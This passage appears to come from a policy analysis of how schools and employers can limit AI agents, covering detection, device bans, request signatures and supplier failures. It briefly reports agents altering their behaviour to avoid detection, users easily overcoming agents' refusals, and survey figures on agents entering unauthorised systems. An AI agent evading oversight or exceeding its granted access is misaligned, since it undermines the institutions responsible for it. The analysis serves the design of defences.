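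Limits are hardest to enforce on search. The AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that Common Sense Media gave them. Los Angeles blocks the AI summaries with an outside app, but the block works only as long as the app recognises the feature, which Google can redesign at any time.

A limit also has to cover the accounts and devices that pupils use. Chrome policies attached to a school account apply when the pupil uses that account on other computers, but they don't cover a personal account. Policies attached to a laptop cover whoever uses it. By default, Google doesn't extend an administrator's Chrome user settings to phones, so an administrator who uses those settings to block an agent for "all pupils" hasn't blocked it in Chrome on their phones unless that default is changed.

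A ban still helps in class. A pupil writing an essay there on a school laptop will find it much harder to hand the essay to an agent, and 58% of the districts in CoSN's survey ban personal devices during the school day or lessons. A ban helps less with homework, which pupils can do on their own devices. The Plymouth principal told Jiang that nearly all his pupils already had Gemini on their smartphones.

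### Detecting agents in learning platforms

Companies that make learning platforms say they can't reliably recognise an agent, because it works under the student's own sign-in. If they could, a school could stop agents from submitting work from any device, including a pupil's own phone. Blackboard's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* concludes that only institutions that control the whole network or device can really keep students from using agents. A spokesman for Instructure, which makes Canvas, said in The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* that the company "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents".

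Instructure has reasons besides technical difficulty for not blocking AI agents. When Yun Moh, who designs college courses, asked it to block them, its executives replied that they didn't want to block AI altogether and preferred to develop new ways of teaching with it. The company also has a deal with OpenAI. But Moh's own IT colleagues, who had no such interest, struggled to detect agents because the agents could change how they behaved. McMaster University likewise describes agents' activity in learning platforms as currently undetectable.

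Moodle, which makes an open-source learning platform, is more optimistic. Its *Field Notes* describes a plug-in from a company called Cursive that looks for agents in writing patterns, movement around the site, browser characteristics and server requests. The plug-in collects thousands of signals per session. *Field Notes* details what it measures, but schools also need its error rates. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest work, a school where 1,000 pupils each submit ten pieces a week would have about 100 false alarms every week. Teachers would either investigate pupils who had done nothing wrong or learn to ignore the warnings.

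A pupil who uses dictation software because of a disability might also trigger more warnings, because dictated text doesn't appear on the screen the way typed text does. A school could use the plug-in to decide whom to talk to, but it would need stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

For a test, the school can restrict the student's computer instead. Joseph Brown, who runs Colorado State University's academic integrity programme, recommends a lockdown browser, which blocks other software while a student takes a quiz. This works much better for a 20-minute quiz than for a week-long essay. Some colleges have considered returning to handwritten or supervised exams, but CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from California's community colleges, warns that this would hurt working adults and students with disabilities who depend on online courses.

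#### Asking agents to identify themselves

Anthology, Blackboard's parent company, wants providers to have their agents attach a cryptographic signature to every request, such as opening a page or submitting a form. The learning platform would check the signature to identify requests made by agents. An administrator could then block agents from quizzes but let them read the to-do list, which isn't possible with Google's lists of allowed sites.

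In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills suggests that AI companies could also tell their agents not to complete work while signed in to a student's account. When teachers tested agents in 2025, some occasionally refused academic work, but The Verge reported that users could easily overcome the refusals. A signature on an agent's requests would be more reliable because the learning platform, not the agent, would enforce the rule. The platform would still miss agents whose makers didn't sign their requests, and a determined student would look for one of those.

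Providers can act quickly when they want to. In 2025 teachers complained that a "homework help" shortcut Google was testing in Chrome made it easy to get answers to quiz questions. Google removed the shortcut by pausing the test, so thousands of schools did not have to block it themselves.

### Unapproved AI at work

Employees break rules on AI as well. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking company policy with it, for example by putting sensitive company information into free public tools, and 57% admitted to hiding their use and presenting AI's work as their own. KPMG advises companies on AI, but the university led the research, and people have more reason to underreport breaking rules than to exaggerate it.

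The study mostly concerned chatbots. There is less reliable evidence about agents that exceed their access. The best-known figures come from SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. In its 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals, 80% said their company's agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had entered systems they weren't authorised to use. SailPoint benefits from alarming its customers, and the figures don't show how often agents go wrong, because a single incident was enough for a company to count. Michael and Roesner's tests are better evidence of how a setting can fail, but they covered five products, too few to show how common such failures are in companies.

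When an agent enters a system it shouldn't, it usually already has technical access, perhaps through its user's sign-in, so a stricter written policy wouldn't stop it.

Companies have stronger sanctions than schools. In May 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on its own devices and networks after staff uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT, and warned that employees could be fired for breaking the new rules. But a company can act on that threat only if it discovers the violation, and it can see little of what employees do on their own phones.

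That problem can become widespread even at firms that have compliance departments and can sack people. American securities firms must keep records of business messages, but for years their employees, including supervisors and senior executives, discussed business in private messaging apps. The firms couldn't keep work off personal phones until a regulator penalised them. In September 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission more than $1.1 billion in penalties.

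### When the supplier fails

A limit can also fail because the company that promised to respect it misuses data, suffers a breach or goes out of business. The Los Angeles school district had all three worries about Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents that it launched on 20 March 2024. A start-up called AllHere built Ed under a contract worth up to $6 million. By mid-June AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, soon switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that Ed had handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's own rules. AllHere went bankrupt, and in November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

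Besides affecting the budget, Ed's collapse made the district's approach harder to follow, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy*, which also cites the district's ban and later return of ChatGPT. Parents who have seen these reversals may doubt the next approved tool, however carefully the district has checked it.

Audits suggest that the handling of data in Los Angeles was less unusual than the speed of the collapse. In 2022 Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit that tests software, examined more than 1,700 apps that American schools used or recommended and found that 96% shared data with third parties. Human Rights Watch reviewed more than 160 education products that governments had endorsed during the pandemic and concluded that 89% put children's rights at risk or violated them. Some sharing is harmless, since an app may need another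 company to store its files. Still, parents can learn little about where their child's data goes from seeing a product on an approved list.

Regulators have acted against education technology companies, but slowly. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and of passing its responsibility for parental consent on to schools. Edmodo had already closed in the United States, and the commission suspended a $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay. In late 2025 the commission took action against Illuminate Education over a breach that had exposed the data of about 10 million pupils almost four years earlier. Three states also reached a $5.1 million settlement with the company.

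Even a large, established supplier can have security failures. Instructure confirmed two cybersecurity incidents in May 2026, and the disruption to Canvas affected schools and colleges across the country, K-12 Dive reports. A security failure involving an agent could do more harm because an agent can change records as well as hold them. A district that buys one therefore needs a way to cut off its access immediately, without waiting for the supplier to act.

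### Why limits hold better at work

Employers and schools can both lock down the laptops they own, but employers have an advantage because much of what they want to protect is in systems they control. If the accounting system requires a manager to approve each supplier's invoice, an employee's agent can't pay one alone on any device, whether or not the company has approved the agent. The company can also allow access to its files only from laptops it manages.

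A school can protect its class rosters in the same way. It could also limit its learning platform to school laptops, since about nine in ten districts in CoSN's survey give each middle- and high-school pupil a device. That would keep most outside agents from opening quizzes or submitting work. But the school also wants pupils to write the history essay themselves, and the limit wouldn't ensure that, because a pupil can get the essay from an agent on a phone and type it into the school laptop.

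Employers can also offer a good substitute for unapproved agents. An employee whose approved agent can write the monthly report has little reason to use her own. A school can offer an agent that gives hints, but that won't replace an unapproved agent for a pupil who wants to avoid writing the essay.

Sanctions are also weaker at school. A company can dismiss someone, while a teacher can refuse to mark an essay only with good grounds for suspicion. Both are limited mainly by how much misuse they detect. Inside Higher Ed's *Leading Through the AI Chaos* (2026), a page for a webinar partly funded by a proctoring company, cites a Harvard Crimson survey in which a third of one graduating class admitted to using AI without permission and 93% of cases went undiscovered. Those students were adults at a selective university who risked serious penalties, so the threat of a low mark probably won't deter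 many 13-year-olds.

The gap between schools and companies is narrower when the company is small. A ten-person firm may have no IT staff and let everybody use their own phones, so its limits on agents would probably hold no better than a rural school district's.

### What this does to each case

The argument for letting administrators set limits is strongest where the organisation runs the system that the agent acts on. For example, administrators should be able to decide who approves a company's invoices or opens a school's class roster. The argument is weaker when it depends on administrators noticing each new product, which is another reason for agents to be off by default, with clear notice before anything changes.

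Bans work reasonably well during lessons but poorly for homework. They may work better for younger pupils, who are less likely to have their own phones, than for 13-year-olds. Mills Rodrigo notes that most districts have avoided bans. Parents who campaigned for the new bans may help enforce them at home. Schools that want pupils to practise without an agent will probably still have to move more of that practice into class.

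The strongest argument for a legal minimum is that it can cover personal accounts, which schools can't control. A law could require providers to turn on schoolwork protections by default for teenagers' agents, or require every agent to identify itself to learning platforms. Identification looks more promising because schools could decide whether to allow agents in each quiz, and regulators wouldn't have to define homework. But either rule would need timely enforcement. Action over Illuminate took four years, which is most of a pupil's time at secondary school, and a similar delay would mean protecting later pupils instead of those already affected. The legal minimum should also be narrow because schools tend to add to such rules, as they did with web filtering.

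### Records that would settle it

Google could show how often administrators choose a setting themselves. Its systems probably record what share of districts changed the Gemini in Classroom setting after August, how soon they did so, and whether small districts took longer. When Google turns the service off by default in 2027, the same records would show how many districts turn it on. The tie to Search will make that result harder to interpret, so the clearest figures would come from settings that districts can change without losing anything else.

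Researchers could test whether bans work by comparing essays pupils write at home with essays they write under supervision in class, in districts with and without a ban. If a ban reduces the use of agents for homework, the gap in quality between a pupil's home and class work should shrink after the ban begins. Researchers would also need to survey pupils confidentially about their use of agents, because a filter's log records only what the filter blocked.

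Companies could measure unapproved use without asking anyone to admit to it. Each employee would get a list of harmless statements and say how many were true, but not which ones. Half the lists would include an extra statement about using an unapproved agent. The difference between the two groups' average counts would estimate the share who had done it. Independent auditors could also check a sample of agents' logs and report how many tasks per thousand involved unneeded access.

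Testing signatures would be cheaper than any of these. A learning platform and a few providers could try them in some districts for a term while researchers ran their own agents on dummy pupil accounts. The share of those agents that the platform recognised would show whether a school could enforce a rule against agents submitting work.
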